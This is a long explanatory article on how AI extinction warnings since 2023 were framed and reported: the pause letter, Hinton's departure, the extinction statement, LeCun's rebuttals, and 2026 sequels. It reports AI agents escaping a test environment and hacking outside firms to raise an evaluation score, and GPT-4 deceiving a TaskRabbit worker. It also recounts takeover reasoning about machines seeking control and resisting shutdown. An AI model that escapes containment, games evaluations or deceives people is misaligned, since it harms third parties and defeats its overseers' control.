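# Morgane Tual's coverage of the 2023 warnings about AI and human extinction

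## Morgane Tual, Le Monde and the debate of 2023

Morgane Tual is a journalist at the French national daily *Le Monde*. Within about nine weeks in the spring of 2023, some of the best-known people in artificial intelligence warned publicly that the technology they had helped to build could endanger humanity, while others of similar standing called the idea absurd.

No article, interview or talk by Tual was available for this account, nor was any work that cites her reporting. The material below on the warnings and on other outlets' coverage is not evidence of how she covered them.

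### The warnings and their background

In November 2022 the San Francisco company OpenAI opened ChatGPT to the public, a program that writes replies to requests typed in ordinary language. In March 2023 it released GPT-4, a more powerful model. Le Progrès Égyptien, a French-language newspaper in Egypt, treated that launch as the symbol of a headlong rollout of ever more "general" AI, which might upend many occupations. It also reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, feared manipulated elections and a disrupted labour market.

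Those worries are serious, but they are not existential risks, which are risks of human extinction or of an irreversible collapse of humanity's prospects. The second kind includes futures where people survive but can never recover what they have lost, such as a tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow. The term excludes disasters that kill millions but leave the survivors able to rebuild, as well as present harms, meaning the damage that AI systems already do through discrimination, disinformation or the misuse of personal data.

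Most scenarios in which AI destroys humanity begin with machines outstripping human capacities and escaping human control, according to Inquirer's *Will AI really destroy humanity?* (2023). The explainer's first subheading, "Paperclips of doom", alludes to a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which a machine far more capable than its makers has the single goal of producing paperclips. Because that goal takes no account of people, the machine would need no malice towards them to turn everything within reach into paperclips or paperclip factories. It would also resist any attempt to switch it off, since it could then make no more paperclips.

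By that summer, executives and AI safety researchers were estimating the probability of disaster, which they called "P(doom)". Fortune (2023) explained the term as the chance of a "large-scale catastrophe", which covers much more than extinction. Two people can therefore give the same figure with very different outcomes in mind, and their estimates are comparable only if each defines doom.

Three events brought the argument to a general audience:

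- On 29 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit organisation, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months.
- On 1 May news broke that Geoffrey Hinton, one of the researchers behind modern neural networks, had left Google and wanted to speak freely about the dangers of AI.
- On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that set the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war.

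Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, was among the prominent researchers who rejected the idea of an existential threat.

### Framing

A journalist reporting such a dispute has to choose what to treat as the problem, whom to treat as an authority and which disagreement to build the story around. Researchers who study the press call these choices framing. A story's framing can favour one side even when every fact is correct. To detect this, a reader has to look at the headline, the order in which sources appear, the labels the writer gives them and the space each side gets.

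The first headlines about the pause letter varied considerably. On the day of publication, the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle ran *Tech experts call for 6-month pause on AI development* (2023), which stated a specific demand and named no celebrity. The Manila Bulletin, a Philippine newspaper, put the celebrity first in *Musk and experts call for halt in 'giant AI experiments'* (2023) and opened the article with "Billionaire mogul Elon Musk". Two days later, Reuters published *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, about four researchers who objected after the letter's organisers had cited their work. The first two headlines present experts as asking for a pause, while the third presents them as objecting to the request and shifts the dispute from the danger of AI to who may speak for the research.

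Labels can also imply factual claims. "Musk-backed" could mean that Elon Musk signed the letter or that his money supported the institute behind it. Reuters had to correct its story about the funding because the Musk Foundation was a major donor to the institute, not the primary one.

The order and weight given to opposing views also affect a reader's impression. Taylor (2023), in *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*, reported a survey of chief executives together with LeCun's view that the threat was "preposterously ridiculous". The full headline put the executives' fear first and added the objection after a "but", as the opinion of one "A.I. godfather". This presented a large group opposed by a single dissenter, although the dissenter was a specialist in machine learning and running a company does not make anyone an authority on it. Putting LeCun's objection first would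 have given a different impression with the same facts.

Bertin's *La lexie intelligence artificielle dans les titres de presse français* (2023) studies how French newspapers perceive artificial intelligence by examining how their headlines use the term. This approach suits questions about the press as a whole, but it is a much weaker guide to an individual reporter because editors write the headlines at many newspapers.

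### Why a signature matters

The same difficulty applies to the rest of the newspaper, because several people wrote about AI for *Le Monde* in 2023. On 1 May, the day the news about Hinton broke, it published David Larousserie's interview with Anne-Laure Ligozat, a professor at the French computer science laboratory LISN, about AI's part in global warming. LISN listed the interview on its website as *Interview d’Anne-Laure LIGOZAT dans Le Monde, par David Larousserie* (2023). Someone could cite it to show that the newspaper cared about present harms, but it would not be evidence of Tual's priorities.

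Newspapers also print material that their staff didn't write. News agencies sell the same report to many outlets, and the dateline, the place name at the start of a story, is often a sign of this. The Manila Bulletin report on the pause letter and the Inquirer explainer, both from Philippine outlets, begin "PARIS, France", and the explainer carries a photograph credited to the agency AFP. Both pieces are more likely to be agency copy than the work of the outlets' own correspondents in Paris. In South Africa, Daily Maverick's *Pause giant AI experiments, Musk and other experts urge* (2023) reprinted the letter itself under a headline and a short introduction, so only those few lines could show the outlet's own framing.

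Any claim about how Tual covered the warnings needs at least one article under her byline. Even then, an editor may have cut the text or moved a paragraph, and a single article may reflect which sources were available that day. Several of her articles from different months would be much better grounds for describing her approach if they quoted the same kinds of people first and used the same terms for each camp.

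## The March 2023 letter asking for a pause

Staff at the Future of Life Institute wrote the pause letter in consultation with AI researchers such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several nonprofit groups working on AI. The other signatories did not help draft it and first learned of it when the institute invited them to sign, according to the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (31 March 2023). The institute's website dates the letter 22 March, but the institute released it publicly on 29 March, probably because it had first shared the text under embargo.

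### The request

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called for an immediate pause only in the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. Training is the stage at which a model gains its abilities by processing enormous quantities of data. Companies could have kept selling existing products, including GPT-4, and continued working on smaller systems. The institute wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include "all key actors". If the laboratories could not arrange that quickly, it wanted governments to impose a moratorium.

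The letter does not define "more powerful than GPT-4", and the institute suggested a definition only in its answers two days after the letter's release. It argued that the total computation in a training run is a good proxy for a model's power, so a pause could cover runs above some threshold, but it did not name a figure. Akhil (2023) pointed out in *Future of Life Institute Newsletter* that OpenAI had withheld the details of GPT-4. Outsiders therefore had no official number to start from.

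The institute asked whether to let machines fill the news with propaganda, automate every job, including the fulfilling ones, build nonhuman minds that could one day outsmart and replace humanity, and risk losing control of civilisation. Only the last two dangers could be existential risks. The letter does not use the word "extinction", which is central to the extinction statement that followed in May.

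The institute argued that a pause was urgent because the laboratories were in an "out-of-control race" to build systems that not even their creators could understand or reliably control. It also cited OpenAI's own statement that it might at some point be important to get independent review before training future systems, and for the most advanced developers to limit the growth in computing power. The institute replied, "That point is now."

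The institute wanted laboratories and independent experts to use the pause to write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. Any system that followed them had to be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". That is the standard of proof in criminal trials, and the institute did not explain how developers could meet it when, by the institute's own account, they could not predict their own systems. Its footnote cites the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, which set a lower standard by requiring that systems pose no "unreasonable safety risk".

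The letter also asked developers to work with policymakers on many reforms, each of which usually takes governments more than six months. These included new regulators, tracking of large stocks of computing power, watermarks to distinguish real material from synthetic, liability for harm that AI causes, and public money for safety research.

### The signatures

Early accounts differ over how many people had signed. Mila, the Quebec AI institute that Bengio founded, put the number in the hundreds in *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*, while IT Business reported more than a thousand. Akhil's newsletter, dated 31 March, gave over 30,000, and the institute's website shows 31,810.

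The largest signature count is the weakest evidence because anyone could add a name through a form on the website. Someone also shared the text on social media before the embargo ended, and people maliciously entered the names of others who had not signed. The institute said it had since improved its checks, but it vouched only for the names at the top of the list.

These signatories had different kinds of authority. Bengio is one of the pioneers of modern AI, and Russell co-wrote the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. Elon Musk runs Tesla and SpaceX, and Steve Wozniak co-founded Apple. Both know the technology industry well, but neither is a machine learning researcher.

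The institute acknowledged that not everyone who signed agreed with every line. At a press conference after the release, Bengio argued that powerful tools can have harmful uses and that "society is not ready to deal with that". He wanted international discussions like those on nuclear weapons, and better ways to audit large systems. He also warned that six months would not be enough to find all the solutions.

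### Objections and replies

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been writing about the dangers of superhuman AI for about two decades, refused to sign the letter. He explained in TIME on the day of its release that the institute was "asking for too little". He thought a six-month moratorium was better than none, but his main concern was what happens after AI becomes smarter than humans, and he thought a laboratory might cross a critical threshold without noticing. Sam Altman of OpenAI complained that the letter lacked technical detail about where to pause. Bill Gates doubted that asking one group to stop would solve anything.

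The Spanish philosopher Daniel Innerarity (2023) published a longer objection, *Moratoire artificiel*, in the French review *Esprit* that April. He called the letter an exercise in alarmism. He thought it wildly exaggerated what AI systems could do and drew attention away from existing problems, a complaint that other critics shared.

His deeper disagreement was about technology and human intelligence. He argued that most inventions have improved on or replaced some human activity, and that losing to computers at chess and Go was no catastrophe for humanity. In his view, the social uncertainty that new machines bring is temporary. He compared the moratorium with the British Red Flag Act of 1865, which required someone carrying a red flag to walk ahead of each motor vehicle. People later found that they could control cars without holding them to walking pace. He wanted people to learn to use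 AI more prudently in the same way, while research continued, like sailors who must repair their ship at sea because they cannot return to port.

The comparison with cars works only if people can control the new machine as a driver controls a car, and the institute doubted that they could. Innerarity answered that human intelligence is less threatened than fearful people think, but he gave little argument for this beyond the history of earlier tools.

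The institute had already replied to the charge of hype. It assumed that artificial general intelligence, meaning systems that match the best humans at almost any task, was possible and would come sooner than many expected. "Perhaps we, and many others, are wrong about this," it added, but if it was right, the implications for society were profound. This argument rests on the size of the stakes and leaves open how probable the danger is. For readers who still thought general intelligence was hype, the institute pointed to existing systems. Researchers had shown in 2022 that a model for designing medicines could also design biochemical weapons. OpenAI had documented that GPT-4, with the right prompting, could trick a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit into solving a test that keeps bots out of websites. The institute also denied that it was neglecting present harms.

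Innerarity saw a contradiction in describing the threat as so serious if six months were enough to neutralise it. But the institute wrote that the reforms would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months" and presented the pause as a way to get competing companies to coordinate and to channel political will. That answer is coherent, though the choice of six months still looks rather arbitrary. The institute also told people worried about foreign competition that the pause was too short for other countries to catch up.

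His practical objections were harder to answer. He saw no reason for the leading companies to accept a limit that might lose them their position, and he could not imagine binding rules in a world where states compete over technology. A moratorium might also push training into secrecy in a field that was fairly open. The institute offered a precedent from biology. Scientists had halted experiments with recombinant DNA, genetic material combined from different sources, and a conference at Asilomar in California in 1975 then set rules for doing the work safely. The AI laboratories, however, were commercial rivals. The institute recognised this problem. It believed the companies would themselves like a pause but might feel competitive pressure to carry on.

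Innerarity still saw some value in the letter as a way to draw public attention to urgent questions. He repeated a remark by Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that it was good that the letter existed. An essay in the French online review La Vie des idées (2025) was more critical. It placed the letter within a "mythology" of superintelligence, which its author also found in the books of the futurist Ray Kurzweil.

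### Choices for a reporter

How Tual covered the letter is unknown, but some of the questions that faced any reporter that week are clear.

A reporter covering the letter has to choose which danger to put first. Opening with propaganda and lost jobs makes the story about politics and work, while opening with "nonhuman minds" makes it about the fate of the species. Both are faithful to the text. The reporter also has to decide how to describe the request, since "a pause in AI" fits a headline but the institute expressly ruled out a pause on AI development in general. The letter could be attributed to the experts who signed it or to the institute, whose staff drafted it and then looked for signatures.

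Other questions were whether the reporter had seen the final wording, whether anyone had confirmed that the people listed had signed, and whether the reporter had questioned a signatory or worked from the text alone. An early version of the letter claimed that OpenAI was already training GPT-5, which Altman denied, and the claim is absent from the published text. A French-language press release on Newswire.ca invited the media to a question-and-answer session, so journalists writing in French had a chance to ask questions.

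How the signatories looked to readers also depended on which critics an article quoted. Innerarity found the letter alarmist, while Yudkowsky found it too mild. Quoting only Innerarity would make the signatories look like the extreme end of the debate, and quoting only Yudkowsky would make them look like moderates.

### From a pause to "pacing"

The laboratories did not pause. They trained larger models, and OpenAI announced GPT-5 in August 2025. That year the Future of Life Institute published a new statement, which more than 134,000 people have signed, calling for a prohibition on the development of superintelligence. The prohibition would last until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers could proceed safely, rather than for a fixed period. Russell denied that this was a moratorium in the usual sense and called it a "proposal to require adequate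 safety measures", according to The Decoder's *The AI pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*.

In July 2026 a request came from inside the companies. A week earlier OpenAI had revealed that its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves, had escaped a locked test environment and then hacked into at least two outside companies to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

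On 28 July employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that the companies might be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They asked the US government to back international work on the technical and regulatory means to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development, so that it could be slowed later if necessary. Unlike the institute, which had asked companies in 2023 to stop a particular activity at once, the employees did not ask any company to slow down yet.

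*1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) gave the first day's count, and Willison (2026) reported 1,324 signatures by 2 August. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The signatories would have to carry out a slowdown, so their signatures are better evidence of worry inside the industry than most of the 2023 signatures. They were still a small minority of the workforce. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced a tally from the first evening in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, which put them at about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's, using staff totals from LinkedIn.

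The employees also confirmed the institute's 2023 suspicion that each company and country was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Innerarity had seen that pressure as a reason to give up on a moratorium, while the employees wanted to build the missing tools because of it. His practical doubts have held up well, but his claim that the alarm rested on exaggerated capabilities is much harder to defend now that AI agents have broken into outside companies without being instructed to.

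Mowshowitz, who supported the statement, thought its careful wording had won it signatures. People who would never endorse a "pause" could accept "pacing", and nobody had to take a position on the full existential danger. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, objected to the vagueness, since "emerging risks" could refer to the misbehaviour of current models or to machines replacing humanity.

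Some of the press coverage didn't distinguish between slowing down and preparing to slow down. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), a version of a CNN story from the Los Angeles station ABC7, said staff had urged the government to "slow the pace of artificial intelligence development". The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* was closer to the text and said the employees wanted neither a stop nor a pause. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of the signatories, told Nolan the same.

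Within seven weeks, the companies themselves had gone further. On 12 September 2026, the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed developing their models more slowly, Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*.

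## Geoffrey Hinton's departure and the extinction statement

Geoffrey Hinton had not signed the pause letter. He told Cade Metz of the New York Times that he did not want to criticise Google or other companies publicly until he had quit his job. He gave notice in April 2023, and Metz interviewed him at his home in Toronto late that month. Metz's article, *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ Leaves Google and Warns of Danger Ahead* (2023), appeared on 1 May.

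Hinton, then 75, had worked since 1972 on neural networks, programs that learn skills from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Few researchers believed in them when he started. In 2012 he and two students built one that learned to recognise common objects in photographs, and Google paid $44 million for their company. One of the students, Ilya Sutskever, had since become chief scientist at OpenAI. Hinton told Metz that a part of him regretted his life's work, and that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that somebody else would have done it.

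Hinton's immediate worry was that false pictures, videos and text would flood the internet until ordinary people could no longer tell what was true. He also thought chatbots might replace paralegals, translators and personal assistants. In the longer term, he feared that AI could threaten humanity's existence, because AI systems often learn unexpected behaviour and people were starting to let them run the code they write.

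Metz also reported Hinton's view that Google had been a "proper steward" of the technology until the previous year. Then Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine, and Google raced to respond. According to DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023), Hinton wrote on Twitter the same day that he had left so that he could talk about the dangers "without considering how this impacts Google". He denied resigning in protest, which readers could easily have inferred from Metz's report, and added that the company "has acted very responsibly".

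Hinton's denial fits most of what he had told Metz. He wanted to speak publicly without considering how each remark would affect Google, which is different from wanting to attack the company. Two days after the interview appeared, he told a conference that he did not think Google had done anything wrong, and he blamed competition between companies and between countries. He also gave his age as one reason for leaving.

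### Why Hinton changed his mind

For most of his career Hinton had assumed that computer models were inferior to the brain, and that machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more. He changed his mind in 2022, as Google and OpenAI built systems that learned from much larger amounts of text. He still thought these systems were worse than the brain in some ways, but he told Metz that what went on inside them might be "actually a lot better".

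He explained this more fully at the EmTech Digital conference, as Brown reported in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*. Large language models have far fewer connections than a human brain, he said, yet hold a thousand times as much knowledge as any one person. This alone is a weak argument for superior intelligence, since a library also holds more facts than any reader remembers.

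Hinton's point about sharing knowledge is stronger. Engineers can run many identical copies of a model on different machines. The model stores what it has learned as numbers, so when one copy learns something, engineers can pass the change to all the others. A physicist has to teach quantum mechanics slowly, to one audience after another. Even if no single copy learned faster than a person, thousands of copies could pool their experience in a way that thousands of people cannot.

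Hinton argued separately for why a more intelligent machine could be dangerous, since intelligence alone would not make it so. AI systems lack built-in human motives such as finding food and staying alive. But to make a system useful, someone will let it set its own subgoals, the intermediate steps towards its task. More control over its surroundings helps with almost any task, so a capable system would soon discover that control is worth seeking. It would not need a body, because a system that had read every novel and all of Machiavelli could manipulate people into acting for it.

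This is close to the reasoning behind Bostrom's paperclip machine. The doubtful step is the move from seeking some control to seeking ever more of it. Developers might be able to train a system to stop at a sensible limit. Hinton put the danger conditionally: "if these things get carried away with getting more control, we're in trouble." The OpenAI agents that broke out of their test environment in July 2026 did so to raise a score, and they gained access that nobody had granted them. That is a real example of systems seeking some control, but it is a long way from seeking ever more.

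Hinton had no remedy. He told Metz that companies should not scale up the systems until they understood whether they could control them, which is close to what the pause letter asked for. At the conference he said that stopping development might be rational but that it was naive to expect it, partly because AI promised benefits in medicine. He also thought limits on AI would be harder to verify than limits on weapons, because nobody could know whether a company or country was working on AI in secret. His main hope was that rivals would cooperate because a machine takeover would be bad for everyone. Many of his students and colleagues told Metz's newspaper that the threat was still hypothetical.

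### The sentence of 30 May

Four weeks later, Hinton signed a 22-word statement from the Center for AI Safety, which reads in full: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." The Center first showed it to a few prominent experts, including Hinton, and it then reached the major AI laboratories, where some employees signed it. Roose (2023) reported in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed by the day of publication.

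The signatories included the heads of three leading laboratories: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The pause letter had attracted few signatures from those laboratories. Sutskever also signed, as did Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Russell's co-author, Peter Norvig. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) also listed professors from Chinese universities, specialists in pandemics and nuclear technology, and Kersti Kaljulaid, a former president of Estonia. LeCun and Meta's other leaders had not signed. The Center confirmed each signatory by email or personal contact, so its list is more reliable than that of the pause letter, which collected signatures through an open web form.

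Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, called the statement a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced such worries only in private. He told Roose that even people in AI wrongly believed there were only "a handful of doomers". "Doomer" is an informal and often dismissive word for someone who thinks an AI catastrophe is likely.

The executives' signatures are harder to interpret than the professors'. A company head who calls his company's technology a possible cause of extinction seems to be speaking against his interests, which is a reason to take him seriously. But Altman also supported government licences for the makers of the largest models, and such licences can burden small competitors more than a company of OpenAI's size. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* recalled that he had threatened to withdraw from Europe because he thought the EU's proposed rules went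 too far, and had then partly taken the threat back. These facts don't prove that he was insincere, but they make his signature weak evidence of which rules he would accept, and the Center's wording did not require him to accept any. Commercial motives explain much less about Hinton, who had just left the industry.

### The missing route to extinction

The Center did not explain how AI might kill everyone. DW pointed out that the sentence also omitted how severe the risks were, how to reduce them and who should be responsible. Freethink's *If we're going to label AI an "extinction risk"* made a similar complaint about the warnings of that spring. It argued that none of the scenarios in the pause letter set out a specific path to extinction, which left readers with "a generic sense of alarm" and nothing they could do about it.

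Hendrycks had deliberately left out the details. The Center wanted to unite experts who shared a general concern but might disagree about what the risks were or how to prevent them. He told Roose that a long list of proposed measures "dilutes the message".

The signatories disagreed widely about the risk, and Hendrycks, Bengio and Lila Ibrahim of Google DeepMind could not all have signed a statement that included a probability. Hendrycks said later in 2023 that he put the chance of catastrophe above 80%. Bengio put it at about 20% that July. His inputs included a 50% chance of human-level AI within a decade and a better than even chance that AI or people would then turn the technology against humanity. Those two figures multiply to more than 25%, so he must have allowed for something else or rounded down. Fortune (2026) asked Ibrahim for her own estimate three years after she signed. She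 replied, "It's not zero," and said that anything beyond that would be guesswork.

The Decoder reported that Charlotte Siegmann, co-founder of KIRA, a think tank that studies AI risks, defended the statement by listing abuse, competition, ignorance, carelessness and the unsolved problem of controlling AI systems. Her defence answers the charge that the statement was careless, but it only lists conditions that would make a disaster more likely, without explaining how one would happen.

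Whether the Center needed to explain how AI could cause extinction depends on the purpose of its one-sentence statement. A beginner playing a chess grandmaster can predict defeat without knowing which moves will lead to it. People who fear superhuman AI reason in the same way, and if the comparison holds, a detailed explanation is too much to ask for. But the comparison assumes that AI will act against us, which sceptics dispute. Hinton's argument about control offers a reason to think it will, while the statement offers none. The statement could lead a government to give extinction risk a higher priority, but officials would have had to look elsewhere to learn what to regulate. Hendrycks also went further in interviews than the statement did. He told ABC's *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI* that AI "poses serious risks of human extinction", while the statement uses no adjective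 to describe the risk.

### One scientist and 350 signatures

Hinton's departure and the extinction statement made very different news stories. Hinton's had a central character, a change of mind and a hint of remorse, and almost every outlet had to take it from one newspaper. Retellings shortened the story. Metz had written that a part of Hinton regretted his work, and had separately quoted him saying that it was hard to stop "bad actors" from misusing AI. The headline of Prakash (2023), *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ just quit Google*, published the same day, dropped "a part of" and joined the two remarks with "because". This made misuse by people the reason for his regret and left out the machines' own behaviour, which was the more unusual half of his warning.

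Newsrooms had to choose how to describe the statement's signatories. The Center's press release was headlined "Top AI Scientists Warn". The New York Times replaced "scientists" with "industry leaders", DW with "top AI executives" and the Australian broadcaster ABC with the "tech world". The Center's label described the list better, since more than 100 professors of AI had signed, compared with the heads of three leading laboratories. But the editors' choice is easy to understand, because scientists often warn about technology and manufacturers seldom warn about their own products. It also gave readers reason to ask what the companies stood to gain, which the word "scientists" would hardly have done.

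In his interview, Hinton gave reasons that others could examine, but he was one man and could be mistaken. The signatures on the statement showed that many specialists were worried, but the statement gave no reasons. The two events were also not independent, because Hinton was among the first to see the statement and his name was one of its main attractions.

No known article signed by Tual covers either event, so how she handled these choices is unknown. A French website for learners of English carried AFP's *'Godfather of AI' quits Google to warn of the tech's dangers* (2023) on 2 May, but that report came from Washington, relied on American media for the news, and has no bearing on her work.

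### Extinction odds in 2026

Hinton later put the chance that AI causes human extinction at, usually, 10% to 20%. In June 2024 he told METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, that his own impression was above 50% and that he arrived at the lower range by allowing for the views of others. He has also told CNN that people who give such probabilities are making "a wild guess", according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026).

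The research project AI Impacts got lower figures from a larger sample of AI researchers in 2023. It asked them for the probability that AI would lead to human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power within 100 years. The median answer was 5%. The mean was higher, at 14.4%, because a minority gave very high estimates.

Most of the public first heard researchers talk like this in the second week of September 2026. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher formerly of OpenAI, resigned and accused the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives". Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that his post drew more than 110 million views on X. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, then backed him publicly. Hubinger put the odds of human extinction within the next decade at over 10% and said that Anthropic still had no plan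 for keeping superintelligence under human control.

Hubinger gave both a number and a deadline, which the Center had avoided doing in 2023. This makes his claim easier to compare with other people's, but no easier to verify. Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board that week, expected humanity to lose control of superintelligence permanently if developers built it without more robust alignment, meaning better methods of making AI do what people want. In that case, he said, "most people could die". Christiano gave no odds that anyone would build such a system, so his claim can't be directly compared with Hubinger's 10% estimate.

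Some readers took Hubinger's post for a blunder. Others took it for "fear marketing", an attempt to make the product look powerful by frightening people, from a company weeks away from a stock market flotation that could value it at $2 trillion. The marketing theory is not absurd, but it fits the facts poorly. Coxon had just resigned, and a company courting investors has little to gain when a senior employee announces that it cannot yet control what it is trying to build.

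Axios compared the estimates to an aircraft maker's head of safety telling passengers before take-off that the next generation of planes has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. Aviation engineers can base such a figure on millions of flights, but AI researchers have no past superintelligences to study, so their percentages reflect their uncertainty. The 10% figure is therefore a poor measurement, but it is still hardly reassuring, since passengers would also refuse to board a plane whose safety nobody could estimate.

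The press had also begun to explain how AI might cause human extinction, which critics had found missing from the 2023 warnings. Axios described two broad possibilities: people could use powerful AI to make biological weapons or attack infrastructure, or a system could evade oversight, copy itself and resist being shut down. The second could become more likely if an AI helped build stronger versions of itself faster than humans could understand them. The 2026 International AI Safety Report had concluded that existing systems could not cause such a loss of control. They would have to become much better at planning over long periods, hiding their actions and resisting shutdown. Altman told Axios that models were "getting superhuman in many of their capabilities" and that "we are just sailing in unknown waters".

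In Washington, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a ban on superintelligence and called his colleagues to a briefing on AI's "extraordinary dangers". The public was already turning against AI over jobs, electricity bills and data centres when the warnings came.

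## Yann LeCun, the other critics and the framing of the dispute

Critics of the 2023 warnings had two different complaints, though news stories often put them all in one camp. Yann LeCun thought the predicted disaster would not happen. Margaret Mitchell, who had helped lead Google's research on AI ethics, complained that talk of distant dangers drew attention away from people whom AI systems were already harming. A person can accept either complaint without the other, for example by agreeing with Mitchell and still finding extinction plausible.

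### LeCun's argument

LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, one of the highest honours in computing, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and the press came to call all three "godfathers of AI". At a press event in Paris on 13 June 2023, two weeks after the extinction statement, he explained why he dismissed the threat.

LeCun said there was "no question" that machines would eventually outsmart people, though not for many years, Taylor reported. He took the same position on the radio station France Inter. According to a summary in the newsletter Parlons Futur, he called ChatGPT good engineering but not revolutionary, and thought it obvious that AI would one day surpass human intelligence at every level. He and Hinton therefore agreed that machines would become smarter than people, but disagreed about what those machines would do.

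LeCun called the fear of an AI takeover "a projection of human nature on machines". That is a good answer to films in which a robot craves power like a dictator, but a weaker one to Hinton, whose argument about control assumed that machines lack human drives.

LeCun's other reasons were practical. He said an AI would run in a data centre with an off switch, and that if developers realised a system was unsafe, "you just don't build it". He compared people worried about AI to someone asking in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe. Turbojets had not yet been invented, and engineers later made them extremely reliable.

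Engineers made jet engines safe partly by studying engines that had failed. If the feared AI disaster is one that nobody can recover from, developers have to get the design right without learning from a failure first. Regulators also have to certify a jet engine before it carries passengers, whereas LeCun opposed rules that would stall AI development and keep research "under lock and key".

The French campaign group Pause IA ranks scientists by their estimates of the risk. Its *Classement p(doom) des scientifiques* puts LeCun's estimate below the chance of an asteroid strike. To justify so low a number, off switches would have to work and developers would have to be careful almost without exception, in every company and country that builds such systems.

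LeCun also misjudged his fellow prizewinners. That spring he told the computer scientist Scott Aaronson on Facebook that neither Bengio nor Hinton gave any significant probability to AI killing everyone. *Transcript and brief response to Twitter conversation* reproduces the exchange, including Aaronson's reply that Bengio had signed the pause letter and that Hinton had called such an outcome "not inconceivable". Both men then signed the extinction statement. Their signatures did not prove LeCun wrong about AI, but he could no longer suggest that they privately agreed with him.

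### The off switch in 2026

LeCun has since left Meta. He is still a professor at New York University, and he co-founded Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs, a company working on AI that learns how the physical world behaves instead of learning mainly from text.

OpenAI paused training after its agents' break-ins in July 2026, which gives some support to his argument about the off switch, because people still had the power to stop. But the agents had already got into other companies' systems by then, and an off switch is useful only if somebody knows in time that they need it.

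LeCun's assurance that developers would not build an unsafe system has held up less well. Anthropic kept developing more powerful models even though Evan Hubinger, one of its team leaders, had said that the company had no plan for controlling superintelligence. When the biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace, they did so together, which gives some support to their employees' point that none of them could easily slow down alone.

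LeCun's "many years" is harder to judge, because researchers disagree about what counts as outsmarting people. The July break-ins are better evidence than Sam Altman's remark that models are becoming superhuman in many respects, because Altman sells those models. Systems that can escape a locked environment and break into other companies' computers on their own are far more capable than the ChatGPT that LeCun described on the radio, and they arrived in about three years.

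### Harms already under way

Mitchell was one of the researchers who objected after the pause letter cited their work. She told Reuters that ignoring harms already under way was a privilege that some people did not have. People who lose a job or a loan because of a biased program, for example, are harmed whether or not experts agree on the odds of extinction.

This complaint does not depend on extinction being impossible. In *On the existential risks of artificial intelligence*, the neuroscientist Romain Brette says he is not trying to prove extinction impossible, and he calls fantasies about evil AI an "anthropomorphic distraction" from risks that already exist.

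The philosopher Anne Alombert (2025) argues in *L’intelligence artificielle peut-elle être collective ?* that the debate poses the wrong problem. She draws on Gilbert Simondon, a French philosopher of technology who criticised treating machines as doubles of human beings, with souls of their own. In her view, a language model is an industrial writing system, and the arrival of a digital mind is a fantasy. She thinks the important question is how automated writing will change people and their societies.

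Alombert draws on Plato's *Phaedrus*, in which an Egyptian king fears that writing will weaken memory because people will stop exercising it. She fears that people who let a program write for them may likewise lose the ability to put their own thoughts into words. She also expects writing to grow more uniform, because the programs tend to produce the most probable phrasing and future models will learn from text that earlier models produced. She blames the few companies that control the technology rather than the technology itself, and she offers Wikipedia, where people write, check and dispute articles together, as an example of software that serves collective intelligence.

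Those are real concerns, and neither the pause letter nor the extinction statement dealt with most of them. But the argument against digital minds does not address much of the fear of losing control. OpenAI's agents needed a goal and enough skill to break into a company, but they did not need a soul or consciousness.

The claim that distant dangers distract from present ones is about attention, so evidence could in principle settle it. In *Les risques de l'IA*, a study of competing stories about AI for the French foreign policy institute Ifri, Benjamin Pajot (2024) argues that the distraction is partly deliberate. He writes that companies and investors lobbied for regulation of long-term risks to gain more freedom in the short term. He also sees their influence in Europe, where Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, took up the theme of extinction in her September 2023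 State of the Union speech.

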